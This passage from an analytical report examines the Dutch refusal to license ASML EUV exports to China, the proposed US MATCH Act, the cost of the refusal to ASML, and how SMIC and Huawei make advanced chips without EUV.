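That case is stronger for EUV now than when the Dutch approved the sale. In 2018 no phone with an EUV-made chip was on the market. By 2024 all the most advanced AI chips came from production lines with EUV machines, so a minister who approved a sale today would take a bigger risk than Kaag's ministry did. Outsiders cannot check how officials weigh that risk, because the government has published no assessment of what Chinese chipmakers would do with EUV, and the American intelligence report of 2019 is still secret.

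The refusal also takes almost no effort to maintain, because it has no end date and needs no vote in parliament. To end it, a minister would have to sign a licence, explain why the risk had fallen and face an angry ally.

Sjoerdsma also wrote that officials judge each application on its merits and that export control is not an export ban. For EUV exports to China, the difference is now mostly legal. Officials can judge each application separately and still refuse every one, and after more than seven years without a licence, a Chinese buyer has good reason to expect another refusal.

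### American leverage over ASML

In 2019 the de minimis rule reportedly kept the United States from requiring its own licence for the EUV machine. But the United States sets the rule's threshold, and in October 2023 it lowered it to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese plants.

If a Dutch minister licensed an EUV sale to China, the US Commerce Department could respond in the same way. ASML would then also need an American licence, which it would presumably not get, so the machine would stay in Veldhoven. The minister would have annoyed the US government and lost some control over Dutch exports.

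ASML also depends on American parts, especially for the light source. It owns Cymer, the Californian company that developed the source, but American export law applies to parts made in California regardless of who owns the factory. During the campaign of 2018 and 2019, US officials reminded the Dutch that they could cut off such parts. A complete cut-off would be hard to carry out because it would also stop deliveries of the machines that Intel, TSMC and Samsung are waiting for.

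The United States could avoid that problem with a narrower rule that lets ASML have the parts but forbids it to put them in machines for China. The original version of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would allow officials to do this by "restricting the end-uses of essential components".

Nor could ASML escape by buying its parts elsewhere. The bill would let the United States control a foreign product on any of three grounds:

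- it has more than zero percent controlled American content;
- it is the direct product of controlled American software or technology, or comes from a plant that is; or
- it contains a chip that somebody presumably designed or made, even indirectly, with American technology, software or equipment.

Chip plants worldwide use American equipment, and a lithography machine needs many chips to run, so the condition about chips would probably cover every machine ASML makes. ASML could not ignore the rule, because it has factories and large customers in the United States.

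American pressure and Dutch security concerns both favour refusing EUV exports, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributes. The older immersion machines provide a partial test, because the Dutch controlled them only after the Americans had done so. This suggests that American pressure can lead the Dutch to restrict more than they would on their own.

### What the refusal costs ASML

ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Its net profit was €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. The company expects China to provide around 20% of its sales for the year. At that share, China would account for about €2.3 billion of the quarter's sales, all from permitted machines and related work.

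China's share of ASML's revenue was higher in 2025. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, puts it at 33% of €32.7 billion, or about €10.8 billion. The share has since fallen as demand for AI chips elsewhere brought ASML more orders.

None of these figures shows what ASML would have earned by selling EUV machines to China, so estimating that requires a guess about demand. If Chinese chipmakers had bought ten in 2025, about a fifth of the 48 that ASML booked that year, they would have paid €2.4 billion at the average price of about €240 million each. That is 7% of ASML's revenue. But ASML would have lost that money only if it could have built ten extra machines instead of diverting ten from other customers.

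The refusal may have cost more in slower years, such as 2023, when some customers postponed their purchases. It also keeps ASML from building an EUV service business in China. Even so, ASML never had these sales, whereas a ban on immersion machines would take away existing customers. Buyers elsewhere might not want the same models in the same numbers.

### Pressure from China

China's ambassador warned in January 2020 that the refusal would harm relations. According to IO+, China protested again over the Dutch DUV controls of 2023. No EUV machine went to China after either protest, and the Dutch government has said nothing in public to suggest that Chinese pressure made a licence more likely.

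China's purchases gave it little leverage. If Chinese chipmakers had stopped buying DUV machines in protest, their own expansion would have suffered first. They bought more machines after the refusal than before it.

Chinese restrictions on raw materials are a more serious threat. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, European companies suffered too, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. But China was responding to American trade measures, so the episode is weak evidence of how the Dutch would react to a threat over EUV itself. Reiners expects that Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if American pressure led ASML to stop servicing its machines in China.

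China has also prepared a legal response. Sjoerdsma told parliament about a Chinese decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own country and that China considers unlawful. The decree allows countermeasures, and China has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) adds that, under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

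These decrees hardly apply to the EUV refusal, because the Dutch government is applying Dutch and EU law to goods leaving Dutch territory, and ASML has no EUV machines in China and so no contracts to service them. The decrees apply much more directly to the MATCH Act, because if the United States ordered ASML to stop servicing DUV machines in China, the company could obey American law only by breaking Chinese rules. China can therefore do more to penalize compliance with this new American demand than with the earlier one to block EUV exports.

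### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer sponsor a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

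The House bill, as introduced, would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese plants it covers.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to refuse exports of that equipment to almost any plant in China, and to refuse practically all equipment and servicing to the listed plants.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify to Congress that all the allies have done this or name those that have not.
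4. The United States applies its own controls to exports from the allies on that list.

Before voting, the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced this text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which is milder in several respects. Officials refuse every application under a "policy of denial", whereas a "presumption of denial" lets an applicant give them a good reason not to refuse.

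| Provision | Bill as introduced | Committee's replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports of covered equipment to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required; officials must certify each year that they judge applications by the same standard as exports |
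| Immersion DUV machines | All, whatever their overlay | Probably all, through a reference to an American control list |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The entry on immersion machines is uncertain because the committee replaced the original's plain wording with a reference to an item on the American list. It removed one of that item's conditions, probably one about overlay. The committee also adopted another amendment by voice vote, so the bill it sent to the House differs somewhat from the text in the table.

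Both versions define servicing broadly, to include repairs, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and the sharing of good maintenance practice. Advising a Chinese engineer who phoned ASML about a fault would therefore need a licence.

The original bill came close to barring ASML from servicing its machines at the Chinese plants it listed. The committee's text leaves officials some room to approve a repair, although Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that they would start by assuming they should refuse. News reports usually describe the bill more broadly, as barring ASML from servicing its machines in China.

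In November he went further, saying that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, Quell reports. That is possible but not certain. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. Dry DUV machines for ordinary Chinese plants are not automatically covered, but American officials could add them if they decided that no Chinese company makes comparable machines in large numbers. The leading Chinese chipmakers would lose access to them in any case.

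### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026 by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It voted on 22 bills that day, mostly about export controls, and only two of them drew more votes against.

Supporters have since tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. American Compass, a conservative policy group, wrote to House leaders in favour of this and said the Senate's draft reportedly contains a stronger version than the committee's. Dutch ministers therefore cannot assume the milder text will prevail.

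The bill's chances improved in November, though ASML had little to do with it. Reiners writes that the bill looked unlikely to pass until new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The revelations weakened Nvidia's Jensen Huang, perhaps the most influential opponent of strict controls in Washington. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Senate bill, signalled support for a group of chip measures in the defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on 7 December that Senator Jim Banks had urged the Senate to pass export controls without delay.

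Others want the MATCH Act changed first. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and said it might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. On 8 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported that Congress was due to vote later that month, while the Republicans still had a majority in both houses, and that Sjoerdsma was about to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

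If the bill became law at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 under the original deadline, or late August under the committee's. Chinese chipmakers could use those months to stock up, as some probably did before the Dutch controls of 2023. Before extending the deadline, officials would have to certify that an extension serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling.

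If the bill passed, its effect would still depend on how strictly the United States applied it. Reiners writes that the White House will have discretion, and that Trump, who has tried to stay on good terms with China's president, Xi Jinping, could decline to enforce the toughest provisions. The committee's text supports this only in part. It requires the Commerce Department to impose controls if allies have not matched them, and it allows only one extension. But officials would decide whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones, which leaves room for a lenient reading now and a stricter one under a later administration.

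### The positions

| | What they want | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of the bill | Allied controls on DUV machines and servicing that match American ones | China makes advanced AI chips on machines that allies still sell and service |
| Dutch government | Its own licensing decisions, case by case | Each country decides its own export controls |
| European Commission | Coordination with the United States by agreement | EU controls already work |
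| ASML | To keep selling and servicing permitted machines | Restrictions make Chinese competitors develop faster |

These positions conflict over DUV machines. The published Dutch objections do not include a demand to resume EUV sales, and ASML's arguments concern business it is still allowed to do.

### Whether DUV machines are a gap in the controls

The sponsors are right that Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines after the EUV refusal. More than 300 of these machines are thought to be running in China, according to IO+, and Chinese engineers have used them with multi-patterning to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

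FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also presents the bill as closing a gap between American and allied controls. That gap has little to do with fair competition in lithography, because no American company sells machines like ASML's. It matters more in etching and deposition, where American companies compete with Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM. The committee's text forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The sponsors therefore have a commercial motive as well as a security one, though that does not make their security argument wrong.

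Their case is weaker on how soon the bill would work. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", but China already has hundreds of them. IO+ reports, without giving a source, that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, a sales ban alone would have little effect on those two companies before about 2029.

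Stopping service would affect them sooner. IO+ estimates that Chinese plants' yields would decline after 12 to 18 months. The estimate is also unsourced, but it fits what is known about how much maintenance lithography machines need. The servicing restrictions are therefore probably the most powerful part of the bill, and the part that would bring ASML into direct conflict with Chinese law.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the bloc's controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But the sponsors' main complaint is about machines that ASML sells to China legally, which an absence of leakage would not address.

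### Whether the decision is really Dutch

A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond a country's own borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

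The Dutch claim is legally correct, since the government in The Hague decides which lithography machines may leave the Netherlands for China. But over the past seven years, the EUV refusal, the DUV controls of 2023 and their extension in 2024 all followed American requests or American rules. IO+ reports that some critics accuse the Dutch government of giving in to pressure from Washington for years.

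The MATCH Act would still go further than what the Dutch accepted in 2024, which left them free to approve sales of the older immersion machines. The bill would let an ally avoid American controls by adopting its own, but only if those had the same practical effect. If American officials later decided that the Dutch had weakened their controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", the officials would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The Dutch would still issue the licences, but American officials would check their decisions.

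The Dutch government has tried to show that it will cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Darroch writes that the Dutch hoped this would convince Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. They could join the pact and still oppose the bill consistently, because they chose to join and could negotiate their obligations under it. But supporters in Congress still tried to pass the bill that December.

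Sjoerdsma had also lobbied in Washington in June, during Dutch ministers' second trip there in a short time over the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that he seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. Jetten and other ministers had also raised objections during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States.

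By late 2026 the Dutch had more European support than in 2020, when a member of parliament urged the cabinet to seek a common position with Germany and France. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide.

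So far this support consists of statements. Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules. He would not say whether the Netherlands would use any of them.

### Whether a service ban would backfire

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' China committee, expects China to build those tools whatever ASML does. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market, IO+ reports.

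Both men expect a Chinese competitor and disagree mainly about when it will arrive. Dassen's reasoning is plausible, because a chipmaker that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its output on a worse Chinese one. A ban would force it to use the Chinese machine, which would give Chinese toolmakers customers, money and practice.

The bill partly addresses this by listing the plants of Chinese toolmakers alongside those of advanced chipmakers. The toolmakers would then lose access to allied parts just as demand for their machines rose. Whether they would progress faster or slower overall depends on how many of those parts they can already make.

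Past experience does not settle the question either. China has worked on its own lithography machines both while ASML was refusing it EUV machines and while it was selling it many DUV machines. Continued sales have not ended China's wish for independence, but they may have slowed individual chipmakers' switch to Chinese machines.

A long service ban would also weaken the influence that ASML and the Dutch government have now. Chinese plants that depend on Dutch parts have a reason to stay within the rules, but after a complete ban the Dutch would have nothing left to withhold. ASML would also have fewer engineers in Chinese plants who could notice what those plants were doing. According to critics cited by IO+, Chinese chipmakers might take apart, modify and copy the machines they could no longer get repaired. They would probably start with machines they could spare, because they would lose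 production in the meantime.

ASML has a large financial interest in this argument, though the estimates of its losses vary:

- JP Morgan, an investment bank, cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% on the expectation that the bill would end Chinese demand for the company's less advanced machines, Darroch reports.
- Dassen warned that a full service ban could reduce revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%, according to IO+.
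- Losing all Chinese business would cost about 20% of revenue at China's expected share for 2026.

Dassen's figure is too high for lost service alone. Based on 2025 revenue, it comes to between €4.6 billion and €4.9 billion, more than 70% of what ASML earned from service and upgrades worldwide in 2024. Estimates of ASML's service revenue from China are usually only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. He was probably also counting lost machine sales, on the reasonable assumption that Chinese chipmakers would stop buying machines that ASML could not maintain.

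### What the bill would change for EUV

Both versions of the MATCH Act cover EUV machines. This would change little at first, because the Dutch already refuse to allow EUV exports to China and the bill accepts licensing policies that have the same practical effect as American controls.

The bill would make the refusal harder to reverse. If a Dutch minister approved an EUV sale to China today, the United States might intervene. Under the bill, it would have to intervene if American officials decided that the approval had weakened Dutch controls. That obligation would last up to five years.

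It could also limit what the United States itself can offer. If American negotiators wanted to let China buy a fixed number of EUV machines as part of a deal, officials could still approve the sales under a presumption of denial. Under the original bill's policy of denial, the negotiators would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

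## What Chinese chipmakers produce without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, but it makes chips with slightly more transistors per square millimetre than those made with TSMC's "6 nm" process, which uses EUV for some layers. Huawei puts these SMIC chips in its phones and AI systems. They take longer to make than TSMC's, and a smaller share of them work. TSMC's newer processes fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The lack of EUV machines explains only part of that gap.

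### What the teardowns found

SMIC publishes little about its advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly from teardowns. A laboratory buys a phone, takes out the processor, slices it and measures the wires and transistors under an electron microscope.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) recount the history of SMIC's "7 nm" chips in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping such chips from a process called N+1. TSMC had made Huawei's phone processors until American export controls stopped this in late 2020. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, which again had a processor of Huawei's own, the Kirin 9000S. The analysis firm TechInsights had the chip in its Ottawa laboratory within days, according to *Mate 60 and the SMIC Surprise*, a chapter of The Fab's online book. SMIC had made the chip with its second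 "7 nm" process, N+2.

TSMC made its first "7 nm" chips on DUV machines and brought in EUV only with a later version, N7+. SMIC's ability to do the same without EUV, in large enough numbers for a flagship phone, was new.

| Processor | First phone | SMIC process | What the teardowns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | N+2 | SMIC could supply "7 nm" chips for a flagship phone |
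| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80 series, November 2025 | N+3 | Density close to TSMC's "6 nm", well short of "5 nm" |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate 90 series, October 2026 | N+3 and N+2 | Two chips bonded on top of each other |

Huawei also used N+2 for its next two processors, so more than two years passed before a denser process appeared in a phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the denser process in the Kirin 9030 and found it much less dense than the "5 nm" processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner then measured the same chip in their own laboratory and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's "6 nm" process.

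A process affects a chip's power efficiency as well as its density. Huawei's fastest core in that chip draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to the process and partly to Huawei's designs.

The Kirin 9050 Pro gains density by stacking two pieces of silicon. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper piece is made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than in the previous chip by the same method, but it counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. The two pieces measure about 121 square millimetres each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), so each processor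 uses about 241 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030. Stacking therefore gives Huawei a better phone chip but fewer chips per wafer. The research firm Bernstein, cited by 凤凰网, thinks this has cut Apple's lead from about four years to three.

### How SMIC prints finer lines than its machines can

Engineers measure how dense a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 36 nm wide with gaps of the same width, for a pitch of about 72 nm. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

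SMIC uses self-aligned patterning to make lines at a finer pitch than its machines can print. The machine prints coarse lines, and the chipmaker coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the pitch is half what the machine printed. Doing this once is called double patterning, and doing it twice is called quadruple patterning.

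The measurements show which version each layer needs:

- Two of the wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. Double patterning can start from 76 or 80 nm, which one immersion exposure can print.
- The finest wiring layer, called M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning would have to start from 65 nm, which is too fine for one exposure, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning and can start from a comfortable 130 nm.

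SMIC also appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. On TSMC's "6 nm" process, the comparable wiring layers have a pitch of about 40 nm and need only double patterning.

The teardown is some evidence, independent of ASML, that SMIC is not making these chips with EUV, because a chipmaker with a working EUV machine would have little reason to put up with quadruple patterning on its finest wires. A cross-section does not reveal the wavelength that printed a layer, however, and Ahmad and Wagner do not try to infer it.

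Some of the density of SMIC's chips comes from their design rather than from lithography. SMIC uses only two fins per transistor, places electrical contacts directly above the transistor's active part, and leaves less space between neighbouring circuits. Fewer fins make a weaker transistor, and tighter spacing makes each circuit more sensitive to its neighbours.

### The cost of one layer

The M0 layer is an example of what chipmakers lose without an EUV machine. Its lines and gaps average about 16 nm wide. A standard EUV machine has a resolution of 13 nm, so the example assumes that one EUV exposure could print the whole layer.

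Self-aligned patterning produces long, unbroken lines, and further exposures have to cut them into separate wires. SMIC now apparently exposes some layers up to four times, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The example therefore assumes one exposure for the coarse lines and three for the cuts. It counts coating, exposing and developing as a single step and leaves out cleaning and measurement.

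| Steps for the M0 layer | With EUV | With quadruple patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 1 | 4 |
| Depositions of film | 1 | 3 |
| Etching and removal | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 17 |

These totals are illustrative. Quadruple patterning would take 15 steps with two cuts instead of three, and the EUV version would take six steps if it also needed a cut.

Every extra step can spoil a chip, and the losses compound. If each step ruins 0.1% of the chips, the 13 extra steps for one layer leave 98.7% (0.999¹³) of those that would otherwise have worked. A chip has several such layers. A hundred extra steps would leave 90%, or only 61% if each step ruined 0.5%. The loss rates and the hundred steps are assumptions, because SMIC does not publish its yields. 3DTested reports that TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expects "significant yield challenges" from multi-patterning on N+3.

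Extra exposures also take up machine time. ASML's latest standard EUV machine processes 220 wafers an hour. Assuming an immersion machine processes 275, four passes reduce that to about 69 finished layers an hour, so SMIC needs about three immersion machines to match one EUV machine on this layer. Advanced immersion machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, so three cost about as much as one EUV machine. The main penalty is therefore probably the additional etching and deposition, the lost chips and the time, rather than the price of the lithography machines.

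Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend AI chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Multi-patterning is unlikely to explain all five extra months, since packaging and queues for equipment also take time.

### Why AI chips suffer more than phone chips

A defect usually ruins the chip it falls on, so large chips fail more often than small ones. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is:

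yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which implies a D of about 0.26. Nvidia uses pieces of silicon, or dies, of roughly 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 12% of chips that size would work.

Huawei seems to have responded to this problem by using smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 combines two of about 400. The formula gives yields of 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller. Smaller dies waste less silicon but leave less room for computing circuits. Real yields could be higher, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

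### Output in 2026

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their arithmetic speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI built its Huawei estimate from the supply of memory for each type of chip. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units supports the total. Huawei's computing power comes to 3.8% of Nvidia's, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, and the gap in practice is probably wider because Nvidia's software gets more performance out of its chips.

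Other Chinese companies also produce AI chips. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though it depended on SMIC for wafers and on scarce memory. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing output in Epoch AI's model, which would put the country's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Plants with EUV make AI chips for Google and AMD as well as Nvidia, so the gap between China and those plants is larger than the table shows.

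Huawei relied partly on foreign components for its chips. The Decoder reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite export controls and used them for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. Many of the chips also contained Korean memory. Huawei's output in those years therefore overstates what Chinese plants could make, and part of the growth in Chinese production in 2026 went to replacing foreign dies.

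### Whether wafers or memory set the limit

SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for "7 nm" and denser chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Other Chinese companies may add to that capacity. Huawei is building its own plants, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, on government orders.

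Nvidia's 5.9 million chips contain about 11.8 million large dies. Assuming TSMC gets 30 to 55 usable dies from each wafer, Nvidia needs only 18,000 to 33,000 wafers a month. SMIC would then have more advanced wafers than Nvidia uses, but it gets far less computing power from each and has to use some of them for phone chips.

Epoch AI emphasises high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, as a limit on Chinese output. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and the United States has restricted foreign supplies since the end of 2024. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. SemiAnalysis likewise forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck.

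Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited "7 nm" capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design AI chips. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of that capacity in 2026 at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%, which leaves 46% for all other companies.

Remarks by Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, support Liang and Li. He said in September 2026 that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that Ascend chips draw on the same capacity as phone chips (AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, 2026). Phones do not use HBM, so a shortage of HBM cannot explain a shortage of phone processors. It also cannot limit the 750,000 Ascend chips, half of Huawei's total for 2026, that use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory.

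The arithmetic supports Epoch AI, however. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips need 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies, of which about 50 would work at a yield of 35%. Huawei would therefore need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's estimated capacity of 60,000. Even at a yield of 10%, it would need only about 12,500. Unless yields are lower than that, either phone chips and other customers' orders take up most of the wafers, or SMIC's usable capacity is well below 60,000. Outsiders cannot tell which without figures from SMIC.

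The number of immersion machines probably does not limit Chinese output of advanced chips. Chinese plants had imported about 343 of these machines from ASML by early 2026, according to an estimate in 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Many of them, however, are used for less advanced chips, and some may no longer run.

### How much of the gap comes from missing EUV

Nvidia produces about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough division of that number into factors that multiply together:

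| Factor | Nvidia's advantage | Connection with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3.9 times | Small if memory is the limit, larger if wafers are |
| Transistor density | Up to 2 times | Direct |
| Silicon area per chip | About 2 times | Partial, through lower yields on large dies |
| Design, clock speed, power and the rest | About 1.7 times | Mostly none |

If the refusal explains only the difference in density, it accounts for a factor of two, and Nvidia would still be 13 times ahead without it. If it also explains the smaller dies, it accounts for a factor of four and leaves a gap of six or seven times. On a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply, the refusal then explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap. If the lack of EUV machines also caused a wafer shortage, and that shortage explained why Huawei makes fewer chips, the share could rise above four-fifths.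 The share therefore depends largely on whether wafers or memory limit Huawei's chip production.

Even the factor of two for density is on the high side, because part of Nvidia's 2026 output comes from an older TSMC process with a smaller advantage over N+3. EUV machines also would not have guaranteed that SMIC kept up with TSMC. Intel has them, but Ahmad and Wagner's comparison implies about 184 million transistors per square millimetre for its newest process, while Epoch AI gives 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips.

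No calculation can fully separate the effects of the EUV refusal and the American chip controls, because each makes the other more effective. Until late 2020, Huawei got EUV-made chips from TSMC, although China had no EUV machines. The refusal hurt Huawei only after the United States cut off that supply. The American controls would also have hurt Huawei less if SMIC had been able to make chips for it with EUV in China.

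SMIC would also have needed years to learn to use EUV, starting in mid-2020 at the earliest with the single machine it had ordered. The US blacklisted SMIC in December 2020 and introduced equipment controls in 2022, which would have made it harder for the company to buy the American etching and deposition equipment that an EUV production line also needs. If the Dutch had renewed the licence and nothing else had changed, Chinese chipmaking would probably have developed much as it did until about 2023, and differently after that.

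### Whether the refusal worked

People who think the refusal failed can point to phones that use SMIC's "7 nm" chips. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence hoped in 2021 that denying China lithography machines would slow the mass production of such chips, but SMIC was shipping them a year later. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that the controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it". SMIC is also licensing its processes, which spreads its knowledge to companies that sanctions against SMIC alone would not reach.

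The controls have also given SMIC customers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes a captive market of Chinese AI companies and reports that SMIC's plants ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented as evidence that the replacement of foreign chips had become irreversible (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But record revenue is weak evidence about what SMIC can do without EUV, because the AI-related products that its co-chief executive named were power, specialty memory and controller chips, most of which do not need an advanced process.

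*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called hardware export controls futile after Tencent trained a leading AI model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then sell to China legally. The paper showed that good software can make up for weaker chips. But TSMC made the H20 using EUV, so the case doesn't show whether China can do without EUV-made chips.

The argument that the refusal has worked rests on how far Chinese chipmakers lag and how few chips they make. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The lag in volume is longer, since even if China expanded its memory production faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026. Yu himself called EUV "valuable" and said Chinese manufacturers were still working towards it.

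The two sides are partly judging the refusal against different aims. One is to keep China from making any advanced chips, which the refusal could never have achieved, since TSMC had already made "7 nm" chips without EUV. Another is to keep Chinese production small and expensive, which the refusal has helped to do, along with the controls on chips, memory and other equipment. The Dutch government has never published a target that would settle which aim to judge it by.

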